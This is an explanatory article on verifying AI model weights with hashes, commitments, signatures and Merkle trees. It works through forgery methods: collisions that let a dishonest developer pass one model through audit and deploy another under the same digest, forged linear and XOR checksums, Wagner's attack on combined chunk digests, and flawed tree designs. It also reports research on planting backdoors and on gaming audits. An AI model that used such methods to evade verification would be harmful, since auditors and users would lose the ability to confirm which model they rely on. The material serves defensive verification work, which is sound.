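# How hashes and commitments to AI model weights are forged, and how to check them

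## What a hash or a commitment can show about a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and together with the architecture and the software that runs the model, they determine what it computes. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them secret and sell access through an online interface (an API), so customers never see the file. Outsiders cannot tell just by looking whether a download arrived intact, who released it, or whether the model behind a service is the one that a safety institute tested last month. Hashes and commitments, which cryptographers developed long before large models existed, can help answer such questions. A hash reduces a file to a short value that anyone can use to recognise the file again, and a commitment does something similar for a file that its owner wants to keep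 secret. How much these values prove about a model depends on a few definitions and on who is trying to cheat.

### Weights, digests and trees

A computer stores each weight as a pattern of bits. In a common format, each weight takes sixteen bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. A hash function processes only those bytes, regardless of how the weights affect the model's behavior.

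A hash function maps an input of any length to a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, which is very widely used, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest. If one bit of a 140-gigabyte weight file flips, about half the bits of the digest change, so comparing the digests doesn't show how similar the files are. Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are far more possible files than digests, but the function is secure as long as nobody can find them.

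A Merkle tree lets someone check one piece of a model without hashing the whole model again. The publisher cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the digests in pairs, level by level, until one value remains, called the root. At one megabyte per block, a 140-gigabyte file has 140,000 blocks and its tree has 18 levels of pairing. Someone who holds only the root can check any block with at most 18 further digests, or 576 bytes. They hash the block, combine the result with its neighbour's digest, hash again, and repeat this at each level. The final value must equal the root.

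### Signatures, commitments and proofs

A digest identifies a file but not who released it. To show that a file comes from them, a developer needs a digital signature, which uses a private key that only the developer holds and a public key that everyone may know. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the signer first hashes the message and then applies the private key to the digest. Anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. Because the signature is computed from the digest, a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same digest.

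Hashes and signatures are suitable when the checker has the files. If the weights are secret, the developer can publish a commitment instead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the content, here the weights, and ρ is a random value. To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and ρ, and others recompute com. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different contents. One simple construction hashes the weights together with ρ. Without the random value, anyone who suspected that a secret model was a copy of a public one could hash the public file and compare the digests. Binding depends on the hash function, because a developer who found two contents with the same digest could open the commitment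 to either.

Journalists often call such a value a fingerprint, as in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a report on Anthropic's proof system. Researchers also use the word for a different kind of short value, one that stays nearly the same when the weights change a little.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove statements about committed weights without opening the commitment and exposing the weights. The prover holds secret data, called the witness, and shows a verifier that a public statement about the data is true. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a private model. The company commits to the model and an auditor tests it. Later, each customer receives a decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's own data. Such a proof system must be complete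 (an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds), sound (a prover who succeeds must possess a witness that fits the statement) and zero-knowledge (the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement).

### What an attacker has to find

Attacks on a hash function differ in how much the attacker may choose.

| Attack | Fixed in advance | The attacker must find | Work for an n-bit digest | Work at 256 bits |
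|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | A digest | Any input with that digest | 2^n | 2^256 |
| Second preimage | An input that the attacker did not choose | A different input with the same digest | 2^n | 2^256 |
| Collision | Nothing | Two different inputs with the same digest | 2^(n/2) | 2^128 |

These estimates are for generic attacks, which try inputs without exploiting any flaw in the function. Against a fixed digest, each trial succeeds with probability 2^−n, so the attacker needs about 2^n trials. Finding a collision takes far fewer trials because each new digest may match any earlier one. After q trials there are q(q−1)/2 pairs, each matching with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of matches approaches one when q is near 2^(n/2). The same reasoning explains why a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday.

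A second preimage and the original input form a collision, so a function that resists collisions also resists second preimages. The reverse need not hold. Textbooks word these definitions differently. In *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004) gave seven exact definitions covering preimage, second-preimage and collision resistance, and worked out which imply which.

The table's second-preimage figure for SHA-256 is lower for very long files. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 512 bits, and an attacker looking for a second preimage can target any of the intermediate values, so a file of 2^M blocks loses M bits of strength. Dang calculates 2^232 operations for a one-gigabyte file, and the same formula gives about 2^225 for 140 gigabytes. NIST's current overview, *Hash Functions*, lists this correction for SHA-256 but none for the newer SHA3-256. The loss doesn't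 matter in practice for model files, because 2^225 operations are as infeasible as 2^256.

### The outsider and the dishonest developer

Suppose a developer publishes weights and their digest, and an outsider who has broken into a download site wants to substitute a version with a backdoor. Because the outsider had no say in the original file or its digest, the substitute would have to be a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same digest. Finding one takes roughly 2^256 hash computations.

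A dishonest developer may want to submit a careful model A for audit and then deploy model B, which is cheaper to run or less restrained, under the same digest. Because the developer makes both files, neither digest is fixed in advance. The developer can prepare many versions of A that behave alike, and as many of B, and look for any version of A that has the same digest as any version of B. With q versions of each there are q² pairs, so at 2^128 versions the developer can expect a match. If the versions of each model differ only near the end of the file, the developer can hash their common beginning once and continue from there, rather than hash all 140 gigabytes for every version. The auditor receives the matching version of A, finds nothing wrong with it, and certifies a digest that also fits the matching version of B.

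Dang makes the same distinction for signatures. A malicious preparer, who writes a message for somebody else to sign, can look beforehand for a collision (two messages with the same hash), get one of them signed, and later accuse the signer of having signed the other. Signers can defend themselves by mixing fresh random bits into the message before hashing it. This doesn't protect people who rely on the signature from a dishonest signer, because the signer controls the random bits. A developer that signs its own models controls them too. Because signers can cheat this way, the strength of a hash function for signatures is generally its collision resistance.

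With a 256-bit digest, the gap between collision and preimage resistance makes no practical difference. Finding a collision takes about 2^128 hashes, and a network that computed 10^21 hashes a second would need about ten billion years for that many. The gap begins to matter when the digest is short or the function is weak. Dang gives the example of a SHA-256 digest cut to 96 bits, which leaves 48 bits of collision resistance, and a single modern graphics card can compute 2^48 hashes within a day or so. Ninety-six bits are 24 hexadecimal characters, longer than the abbreviated digests that many web pages display. The older function SHA-1 has a similar gap. NIST still rates it at 160 bits against preimages but at less than 80 against collisions, and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. A SHA-1 digest may therefore still stop a stranger from substituting a different file,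 even if it no longer stops the publisher from preparing two files with the same digest.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The simplest claim about a model is that its bytes are unchanged. Checking it requires the file and a reference digest from a source that an attacker could not also have altered. If one web page carries both the file and the digest, whoever replaces the file can replace the digest too, and the comparison will succeed. With a good reference, the comparison detects even tiny changes, which matters because small changes can be harmful. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changes to about 0.02% of a model's parameters planted a lasting backdoor. The article also describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public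 dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model leaked project credentials when triggered, and the researchers warned that almost nothing companies run today would detect it. Comparing digests would reveal either change.

Showing that a named party released the weights also takes a signature and some reason to believe that the key belongs to that party. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, attaches the words "as attested by identity A" to every kind of claim: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. The signature proves that A made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Believing the statement still requires trusting A, and the coalition expects users to stop trusting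 a signer who turns out to have lied. Several standards now specify how publishers sign a release that consists of many files.

Neither a digest nor a signature of a model's weights can show that a running service uses those weights. An API customer never receives the weights, and the provider can quote the published digest while running a different model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, covers the main ways to link a digest to the computation a service runs. A processor with suitable security features can sign a statement about the software and model it has loaded, which requires trust in the manufacturer and its handling of keys. A provider can attach a cryptographic proof to a reply, though producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than producing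 the reply. Or a third party can run the same input through the same weights and compare the results, provided the computation is repeatable enough to distinguish a real discrepancy from normal variation between runs.

Comparing digests cannot show that one model descends from another. Further training can change almost every weight, as can quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, and the new model's digest then no longer matches the original's. Evidence of descent can come from a signed record, made at the time of the change, that contains both models' digests, or from a statistical comparison of the two models' weights or replies, as in lineage tests.

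No claim on this list implies the others. For example, a service may run something other than the correctly signed file, or provably run weights whose origin nobody knows. All four claims can hold for a model that behaves badly. Luck and colleagues show how a provider who knows the audit data in advance can forge training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit but fails in use. In one of their experiments, the model scored above 99% on the audit set and below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The attack works even if cryptography guarantees that the audited and deployed models are identical, and six of the nine published auditing schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to it. They propose requiring audits to use test data independent of both the model and its training data.

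### Equal and unequal digests

Two files with equal digests are identical, unless someone has found a collision. A model run from identical weight files may still give different replies, because the software, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units for the model) also affect its output. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends that publishers sign a manifest, which lists every file in a release with its digest.

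Unequal digests show only that the files differ somewhere. Saving the same numbers in another file format changes the digest. Two files in the same format can also define the same model, even if their weights differ in nearly every position.

Take a layer with 4,096 hidden units. It receives a vector x, computes σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately, and passes the result to the next layer, which multiplies it by W₂. Each hidden unit owns one row of the matrix W₁, one entry of b₁ and one column of W₂. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units, and replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Because σ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it, and because PᵀP is the identity, the reordering cancels:

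W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁).

The next layer adds up contributions from all the units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The units have 4,096! possible orders, a number with more than 13,000 digits. Unless two units are identical, each order gives a different file, but all the files compute the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which traces the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, counts 10^3498 equivalent arrangements for a small network with three layers of 512 units, compared with an estimated 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. In transformers, the architecture of today's language models, attention heads can be reordered in the same way as ordinary hidden units, according to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026).

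Reordering is only one such symmetry. Some activation functions σ satisfy σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any positive α. For these, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its b₁ entry by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged.

On real hardware, a reordered model may differ from the original in the last digits of its intermediate values, and occasionally in a word of its output. Computers round after each addition, and *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can change the result. Rescaling by a factor of two normally avoids these differences because it causes no rounding.

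Both kinds of attacker can use these equivalent files. A dishonest developer searching for a collision has plenty of harmless variants to try, since even 35 units can be ordered in more than 2^128 ways. Someone who has copied a model without permission can shuffle its units so that the copy's digest won't match any on a list of known digests. But anyone who holds both files can usually undo the shuffle by comparing the two networks' weights to match their units, which Ainsworth and colleagues generally do within seconds to a few minutes.

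Testing a model's behaviour is no substitute for checking its digest either. In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm where a model came from before they test how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is".

### Customers, auditors and regulators

The claim about running services has become the most pressing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that a provider could send a customer's request to a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server could tamper with the text, and the answer would still seem competent. An outside evaluator cannot confirm that the public gets the model it tested, and its results may no longer apply if the developer has since modified the model. Anthropic also has regulators in mind.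 Infobae's list of uses for Anthropic's proofs includes helping authorities who require companies to serve only approved models.

Public documents do not currently fill the gap. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 developers' published disclosures and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them using the information released with them.

Evaluators are starting to test models that they cannot inspect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners. A Gemini Flash Lite model is tested on confidential questions inside protected hardware, where Google cannot see the questions and the evaluators cannot see the weights. An evaluator in this position has results for a file it has never held, and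 needs a value that ties those results to whatever the company serves afterwards.

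## Choosing a hash function for weight files

A hash can reliably tie an evaluator's results to a hidden model only if the hash function resists collisions, because the developer makes the file and could otherwise prepare two files with the same hash. The function must also be fast enough to hash 140 gigabytes in a reasonable time. Several standard functions meet both requirements. Forgeries become possible when engineers find these functions too slow and use a quick checksum instead, or when they hash a file in pieces and combine the results carelessly.

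### SHA-256, SHA-3 and BLAKE3

The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, and NIST standardised it in 2002 as part of the SHA-2 family. Nobody has published a collision for the full function. SHA-3, which NIST standardised in 2015, has a different internal design, so a flaw in SHA-2 would probably not carry over to it. NIST (2022) advises federal agencies to use either family in place of SHA-1. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposes to retire the 224-bit members of both families at the end of 2030. BLAKE3, released in 2020, descends from a finalist in the competition that produced SHA-3. It has no known practical weakness, but cryptographers have studied it for less time and NIST has not approved it, which rules it out for some government work.

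The speeds below are round figures for one core of a recent server processor and can easily vary by a factor of two between machines. Each time is the file size divided by the speed.

| Function | NIST standard | Rough speed on one core | Time for 140 GB | Parallel hashing of one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Yes | 2 GB/s with built-in SHA instructions, 0.5 GB/s without | 70 seconds, or nearly 5 minutes | Needs a tree built on top |
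| SHA3-256 | Yes | 0.5 GB/s | Nearly 5 minutes | Needs a tree, or the related function ParallelHash |
| BLAKE3 | No | 4 GB/s | 35 seconds | Built in |

SHA-256 cannot start on a block until it has finished the one before, so extra cores don't help. BLAKE3 splits its input into 1,024-byte pieces and joins their hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets many cores work at once. A publisher can get much the same benefit from SHA-256 by hashing large blocks separately and building a tree over the digests. With 16 cores, even the slowest function in the table could then process 8 gigabytes a second, slightly more than a fast solid-state drive delivers. The drive would then limit the speed, and 140 gigabytes would take about 20 seconds with any of the functions.

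Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from protected hardware, reports that packaging a model with a hash tree over 4,096-byte blocks took 4 minutes 5 seconds for 183 gigabytes and 13 minutes 25 seconds for 554 gigabytes. At these rates, 140 gigabytes would take about 3 minutes. These times include writing a new disk image as well as hashing. The tree adds about 0.8% to the stored size, because each block needs one 32-byte digest and the upper levels are small.

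For most releases, SHA-256 is the sensible default because nearly every computer can already check it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes an open-source library for signing models. The library supports SHA-256 and BLAKE2, the predecessor of BLAKE3, and can hash files whole or in shards. A publisher who uses a hash tree has to state the block size and the number of digests under each node, because the root depends on both. The root won't match the plain SHA-256 digest of the same file. Proofs about secret weights require different functions, such as Poseidon, which are slow on ordinary processors.

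### What it costs to break MD5 and SHA-1

Some download pages and backup tools still use SHA-1 or MD5, a 128-bit function from 1992. Researchers have broken the collision resistance of both. The kind of collision that is easier to compute is an identical-prefix collision, in which the two files are identical except for a short stretch of random-looking bytes. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with any two files and computes a different ending for each so that their digests match.

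*Chosen-prefix Collisions for MD5 and Applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger) reduced the time needed to find a chosen-prefix collision for MD5 to about a day on an ordinary four-core computer. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) reported a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. The computation took two months on 900 rented graphics cards and cost 75,000 US dollars, though the paper estimated that a repeat would cost less.

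| Function | Kind of collision | Hash computations | Published time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Identical prefix | 2^16 | Under a second on one core |
| MD5 | Chosen prefix | 2^39 | About a day on a four-core PC |
| SHA-1 | Identical prefix | 2^61.2 | US$11,000 |
| SHA-1 | Chosen prefix | 2^63.4 | US$45,000 |
| MD5 and SHA-1 together | Either | 2^67.2 | US$720,000 |

The time in the first row comes from *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, the 2009 slides by Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues. Hardware has become faster since these estimates were made.

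A dishonest developer needs a chosen-prefix collision to have model A audited and then deploy model B. The added endings are short. Leurent and Peyrin used nine 64-byte blocks and part of a tenth, about the size of 300 sixteen-bit weights. A developer could hide that much in a file's metadata or in a tensor (an array of weights) that the software never reads. An identical-prefix collision can be enough if the file format allows code, as some older weight formats do. The developer puts both models into the file, with a short piece of code that loads one or the other depending on the colliding bytes.

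Stevens and colleagues published one MD5 digest as a commitment to their prediction of the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They had prepared 12 PDF files with that digest, each naming a different winner, and could later reveal any of them as their prediction. A developer who committed to a model with MD5 could likewise prepare a dozen models with the same digest and later present any of them as the original.

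Publishing an MD5 and a SHA-1 digest side by side adds less protection than one would expect. An attacker can produce 64 SHA-1 collisions one after another, each offering two versions of a short stretch of the file. Combining these versions in every possible way gives 2^64 files with the same SHA-1 digest. MD5 digests have only 128 bits, so by the birthday argument two of those files probably share an MD5 digest too. The extra digest makes the attack about 16 times as expensive, whereas SHA-256 would make a collision infeasible.

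SHA-1 also survives in Git, the version-control system behind many model repositories, which has traditionally used it to name each version. Current Git software detects the known collision techniques, and large weight files usually have their own SHA-256 digests. Even so, if a reference must be reliable even when the publisher is dishonest, the files' SHA-256 digests are a better choice than the name of a Git version.

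### Linear checksums

Weights often sit in the memory of a graphics processor, which can compute a simple checksum in little more time than it takes to read them. The checksum is the remainder when the sum of the products rᵢwᵢ is divided by a prime p, where rᵢ is a public coefficient chosen for each weight wᵢ. Any change to a single weight changes the result, as long as p divides neither the coefficient nor the change, but changes to several weights can cancel out.

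Such a checksum is easy to forge. With p = 101, coefficients (3, 7, 11) and weights (5, 9, 2), the sum is 15 + 63 + 22 = 100, so the digest is 100. If an attacker raises the first weight from 5 to 6, the sum grows by 3. The attacker can cancel this change by adding 14 to the second weight, which adds 98 and brings the total increase to 101, or zero modulo 101. The new weights (6, 23, 2) give 18 + 161 + 22 = 201, so the digest is still 100.

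The same step works at any size. If the attacker changes weight i by δ, changing weight j by −δ·rᵢ·rⱼ⁻¹ mod p restores the digest, where rⱼ⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by rⱼ modulo p. With a large prime, this may turn weight j into a number that no real model would contain, but the attacker can spread the correction over many weights. Even in the small example, the weights (6, 7, 3) also give 100, with no weight changed by more than 2. A model with 70 billion weights offers far more combinations. Using several checksums at once doesn't help much, because m checksums give m linear equations, and an attacker who can change m + 1 weights can satisfy them all.

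A related shortcut replaces addition with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, the function *torch.hash_tensor* converts each element to a 64-bit number, treats the bits as an integer and XORs all the integers together. XOR is currently the only mode listed in its documentation, which contains no claim about security.

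The function cannot serve as a cryptographic digest. XOR ignores order, so swapping any two weights leaves the result unchanged, even though the model may now behave differently. Equal elements also cancel in pairs, so a tensor that contains every value twice gives zero. For models stored in bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format, at most 19 of the 64 output bits can vary, which leaves about half a million possible values. A bfloat16 number has only seven fraction bits and the 64-bit format has 52, so the lowest 45 bits are always zero after conversion, and XOR keeps them zero.

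The function is still convenient for debugging. Changing one ordinary number in a tensor always changes the result, and an engineer can quickly check whether two runs produced the same tensor, or whether a copy between devices went wrong, without moving the data off the GPU. Unequal results prove that the tensors differ, but equal results are only weak evidence that they match, and no evidence if somebody had a reason to make the results match.

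### Combining the digests of chunks

A more careful engineer might split the file into chunks, apply SHA-256 to each, and combine the digests by XOR or addition. This looks much safer, since every bit goes through a strong function. It also lets one update the hash after a small edit without reading the whole file again, which was the goal of Bellare and Micciancio's *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*. Their scheme hashes each chunk together with its position number and combines the results with some operation. When a chunk changes, one removes its old digest from the total and puts in the new one. Separate machines can each hash their share of the chunks, in any order.

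Whether the result is secure depends on the combining operation, and XOR fails. Suppose an outsider has planted a backdoor in a model and wants the altered file to have the published digest T. The outsider prepares two harmless variants of each of n chunks, for example by flipping the lowest bit of one weight. Let S be the XOR of all chunk digests with the first variants in place, and let dᵢ be the XOR of the two digests for chunk i. Switching chunk i to its second variant changes the total by exactly dᵢ. The outsider therefore needs values y₁, …, yₙ, each 0 or 1, for which

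y₁d₁ ⊕ y₂d₂ ⊕ … ⊕ yₙdₙ = S ⊕ T,

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Each of the 256 bit positions gives one linear equation in the unknown y's. Gaussian elimination, the method for simultaneous equations that students learn at school, solves them almost instantly.

Bellare and Micciancio proved that, for n chunks, a solution exists with probability at least 1 − 2^256/2^n. This bound is one half for 257 chunks and 15/16 for 260. With 260 chunks of 4 MiB each, the attacker computes 520 chunk digests, hashing roughly two gigabytes. Including position numbers in the hashes doesn't prevent the attack, because each chunk stays where it is. The attack doesn't require breaking SHA-256. It finds an input for a digest fixed in advance, so it helps a stranger who has broken into a download site as much as a dishonest developer.

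Addition modulo 2^256 resists Gaussian elimination because carries from one bit to the next make the equations nonlinear. *A Generalized Birthday Problem* (Wagner, 2002) gives an algorithm that breaks it. An ordinary birthday search finds a match between two lists. Wagner's algorithm uses many lists, one for each chunk, and picks one entry from each so that the entries sum to a chosen target. Subtracting the target from every entry in one list turns the problem into finding a sum of zero.

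For a model, the attacker can use 2^15 chunks with 2^16 variants of each. At 4 MiB per chunk, this comes to about 137 gigabytes, nearly all of a 140-gigabyte file. Each chunk's variants form a list, and the algorithm merges the lists in pairs. Each pair gives 2^32 sums, and the attacker keeps the roughly 2^16 whose lowest 16 bits are zero. The next round merges the new lists in pairs and clears the next 16 bits, again leaving about 2^16 sums in each. Carries move only upwards, so later additions don't disturb the bits already cleared. After 14 rounds, two lists remain, with 224 bits cleared. About one of their 2^32 possible sums will also have zeros in the last 32 bits.

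With k lists and n-bit digests, the search takes about k·2^(n/(1 + log₂ k)) steps. For k = 2^15 and n = 256, the exponent is 256/16 = 16, so the search takes about 2^31 steps, compared with 2^256 for an unstructured search. An ordinary computer can do 2^31 steps in minutes to hours, depending on the program.

The attacker can produce the variants just as easily. By flipping or keeping the lowest bit of each of the last 16 weights in a chunk, the attacker gets 2^16 versions. They share almost all their bytes, so the attacker hashes the common part once and then finishes the hash in 2^16 ways. The forged file differs from the attacker's intended model in at most 524,288 weights, fewer than one in 100,000, and only in the lowest bit of each.

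Wagner found the weakness in a proposal for secure network disks, which added digests modulo 2^256. He could find a 128-block input for any chosen digest with about 2^40 work, and he reduced this to 2^28 by exploiting further details of the design. Several other systems had used a modulus of only 128 bits. Bellare and Micciancio had proposed addition with a "large enough" modulus without recommending a size. Wagner calculated that the modulus would need far more than 1,600 bits to give 80 bits of security, and he doubted that addition would then keep its speed advantage.

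Multiplication modulo a large prime is safer. Bellare and Micciancio proved that if the chunk hash behaves like a random function, finding collisions is at least as hard as computing discrete logarithms (recovering the exponent x from g^x). They knew of no attack even if discrete logarithms became easy to compute, but Wagner later showed that his algorithm would then provide one, because logarithms turn products into sums and the algorithm works on sums.

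Model publishers can usually avoid the question by using a Merkle tree. Bellare and Micciancio rejected trees because updating one requires storing all the intermediate digests. For a 140-gigabyte model split into one-megabyte blocks, the digests take up about nine megabytes, which is negligible compared with the weights.

### Checksums at a random point

A linear checksum becomes trustworthy if nobody can know its coefficients until the file is fixed. The usual way to arrange this treats the file as a polynomial. Two parties who each hold a copy split it into L numbers w₀, w₁, …, and one of them draws a random r. Both compute

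f(r) = w₀ + w₁r + w₂r² + … mod p

and compare the results. If the files differ, subtracting one polynomial from the other leaves a nonzero polynomial of degree below L, which has fewer than L roots. The chance that a random r happens to be one of them is at most L/p.

In the earlier example, the polynomials for the original weights (5, 9, 2) and the forged weights (6, 23, 2) differ by 1 + 14r, which is zero modulo 101 only at r = 36. A checker who draws r at random from the 101 possible values will miss the forgery once in 101 times on average.

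A file of 140 gigabytes contains about 2^35 four-byte numbers. With a prime near 2^61, such as 2^61 − 1, the probability of error is at most 2^35/2^61 = 2^−26, or about one in 67 million. Checking a second independent point reduces this to 2^−52. The parties exchange only a few bytes, and each does one multiplication and one addition per number.

The checker must draw r after the file is fixed. Someone who knows r before choosing the file faces an ordinary linear checksum with coefficients 1, r, r² and so on, and can forge it like any other. The checker must therefore draw a new r for each check, and cannot publish one value of f(r) for everyone to use later, as they could with a SHA-256 digest. Some protocols derive r from a hash of the data instead of having a person draw it. A forger can then keep changing the file until the hash gives an r for which the forgery passes, which takes about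 67 million attempts at an error probability of 2^−26. Such protocols need a much larger prime.

PyTorch contains a hash that rests on a similar idea. *Add torch.utils._content_store (#99809)*, a note on a code change, explains that the developer expected a conventional cryptographic hash to take minutes for each snapshot of up to 80 gigabytes of tensors, and so wrote a faster hash for graphics processors. It multiplies the data by random parameters, combines the results by XOR, and joins five 32-bit values into one of 160 bits. This is suitable for avoiding saving the same tensor twice, but the guarantee applies only to data chosen without knowledge of the parameters. An attacker who can predict them can use the XOR attack here too, with a little over 160 elements that can each take two values.

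### Lattice-based hashes

Linear hashes can also be safe with public coefficients, if the numbers they act on must stay small and there are enough equations. Write the weights as a column w and choose a public random matrix A. The hash is Aw mod q, which has one number for each row of A. Two files w and w′ with the same hash satisfy A(w − w′) = 0 mod q. Gaussian elimination quickly finds such differences, but most of their entries are very large. If the checker accepts only small entries, the forger must find a short solution, which means finding a short vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Anyone can do this by hand with one equation and three weights, as the change from (5, 9, 2) to (6, 7, 3) showed, but the best known algorithms take impractically long with hundreds of equations and suitable sizes.

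Bellare and Micciancio used this problem to repair the addition of chunk digests. Their LtHASH hashes each chunk to a long list of numbers, then adds the lists position by position. They suggested 500 positions and a 110-bit modulus, which makes a digest of 55,000 bits, or nearly seven kilobytes, but acknowledged that experts disagreed about how many positions were necessary. Like simple addition, LtHASH lets one update the digest after an edit or add up partial results from many machines.

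Small parameters can undo the advantage. The Ethereum Foundation analysed a hash of this type with 1,024 input bits and 8 output numbers modulo 2^64, whose designers had claimed that it was hard to invert but had not said how hard. Wagner's method can find an input for a given digest in about 2^131 steps, far fewer than the 2^512 that the 512-bit output might suggest. The attacker divides the input into 8 groups of 128 bits, lists the 2^128 possible contributions of each group, and merges the lists. An attack of 2^131 steps is still far beyond any computer, but the length of such a digest is a poor guide to its strength.

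Anyone who relies on a lattice-based hash should look for a published estimate of its security against both Wagner's method and current lattice algorithms. The checker has to enforce the size limit on inputs, because forgery is easy if it accepts oversized numbers. The hash's matrix should come from a public seed, because someone who builds it privately can hide a shortcut for finding collisions in it.

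### Mistakes in building a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree made with SHA-256 is as collision-resistant as SHA-256 only if different files always lead to different sequences of hash inputs. Several common designs don't meet this condition, so an attacker can produce two files with the same root without finding a SHA-256 collision.

One mistake in building a hash tree is to hash data blocks and pairs of digests in the same way. For a file with four blocks b₁ to b₄ and a hash function H, the level above the blocks' digests is made by hashing H(b₁)‖H(b₂) and H(b₃)‖H(b₄), where ‖ means joining two strings. A file whose only two blocks are those joined strings has a tree with one level fewer but the same root. An attacker can likewise present a pair of digests as a block of weights, with a proof one step shorter than usual. Putting a different byte in front of blocks and pairs before hashing them (0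 and 1, say) prevents this. Fixing the tree's depth and rejecting blocks of the wrong size also helps.

Another error can occur in trees with an odd number of blocks. Some programs pair the last digest with itself, so a file with blocks a, b, c gets the same root as one with blocks a, b, c, c. Bitcoin's tree has this property, and in 2012 its developers added a check after a researcher showed that such duplicates could make computers on the network reject valid data. A program loading a weight file might ignore the extra block or read it as part of another tensor. It is safer to pass the unpaired digest up to the next level unchanged.

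Missing lengths cause a similar problem. If a program pads the last block with zeros and doesn't record where the data ended, a file that ends partway through the block has the same root as one that contains those zeros. Standard hash functions avoid this for their own input. MD5, for instance, appends the message length before processing the final block. A tree needs its own record of the total length, and so does the polynomial checksum, which otherwise gives the same result for a file and the same file with zeros added at the end.

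Two different weight tensors can consist of the same bytes, so hashing the bytes and their length does not always distinguish them. The same 16 million numbers can fill a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 or one of 2,000 by 8,000, and the same sixteen bits represent different numbers in bfloat16 and float16. A program that hashes tensors one at a time from memory should therefore include each tensor's name, shape and number format in the hash, and put a length before every field so that the end of one cannot be mistaken for the start of the next. Hashing the complete file usually covers these details, because the common formats store them in a header.

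Some programs shorten digests to save space. According to miknet's *Optimizing a Birthday Attack*, librsync, a library used by several backup tools, kept only 64 bits of each chunk's hash by default, so a birthday search needed only about 2^32 attempts to find a collision. Shortening the digests at a single level of a hash tree creates the same weakness. If the inner digests have 64 bits, an attacker can find two different blocks whose digests match at that level, and every digest above them will match too, even if the root has its full 256 bits.

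## Listing, signing and checking the files of a released model

A sound hash function lets anyone recognise a single file, but a released model is a folder of files, and software reads several of them before the model produces any output. The weights alone are often split across multiple files. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, recommends pieces of around 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat, so a 140-gigabyte model would come in about seven. To let outsiders check a release, a publisher lists every file with its digest in a manifest and signs the manifest. The downloader checks who signed it and compares the listed digests with the files that arrived. Attackers rarely need to break the cryptography, because they can often use a file missing from the manifest or rely on the downloader not checking who signed it.

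### What the manifest must cover

Each part of a release can change the model's behaviour while the other parts stay the same.

| Part of the release | What it does | What changing it alone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files, or shards | Hold the learned numbers | Change what the model computes |
| Configuration | Sets the number of layers, scaling constants and similar values | Make the same weights compute something else |
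| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbers that the model receives | Swap the entries for "safe" and "unsafe", so that the model receives the opposite of what the user typed |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into one text | Slip a hidden instruction into every conversation |
| Computation graph | Lists the operations to perform and their order | Add behaviour that the weights do not contain |
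| Code | Loads or runs a model with an unusual design | Do anything that the user's account may do on that machine |

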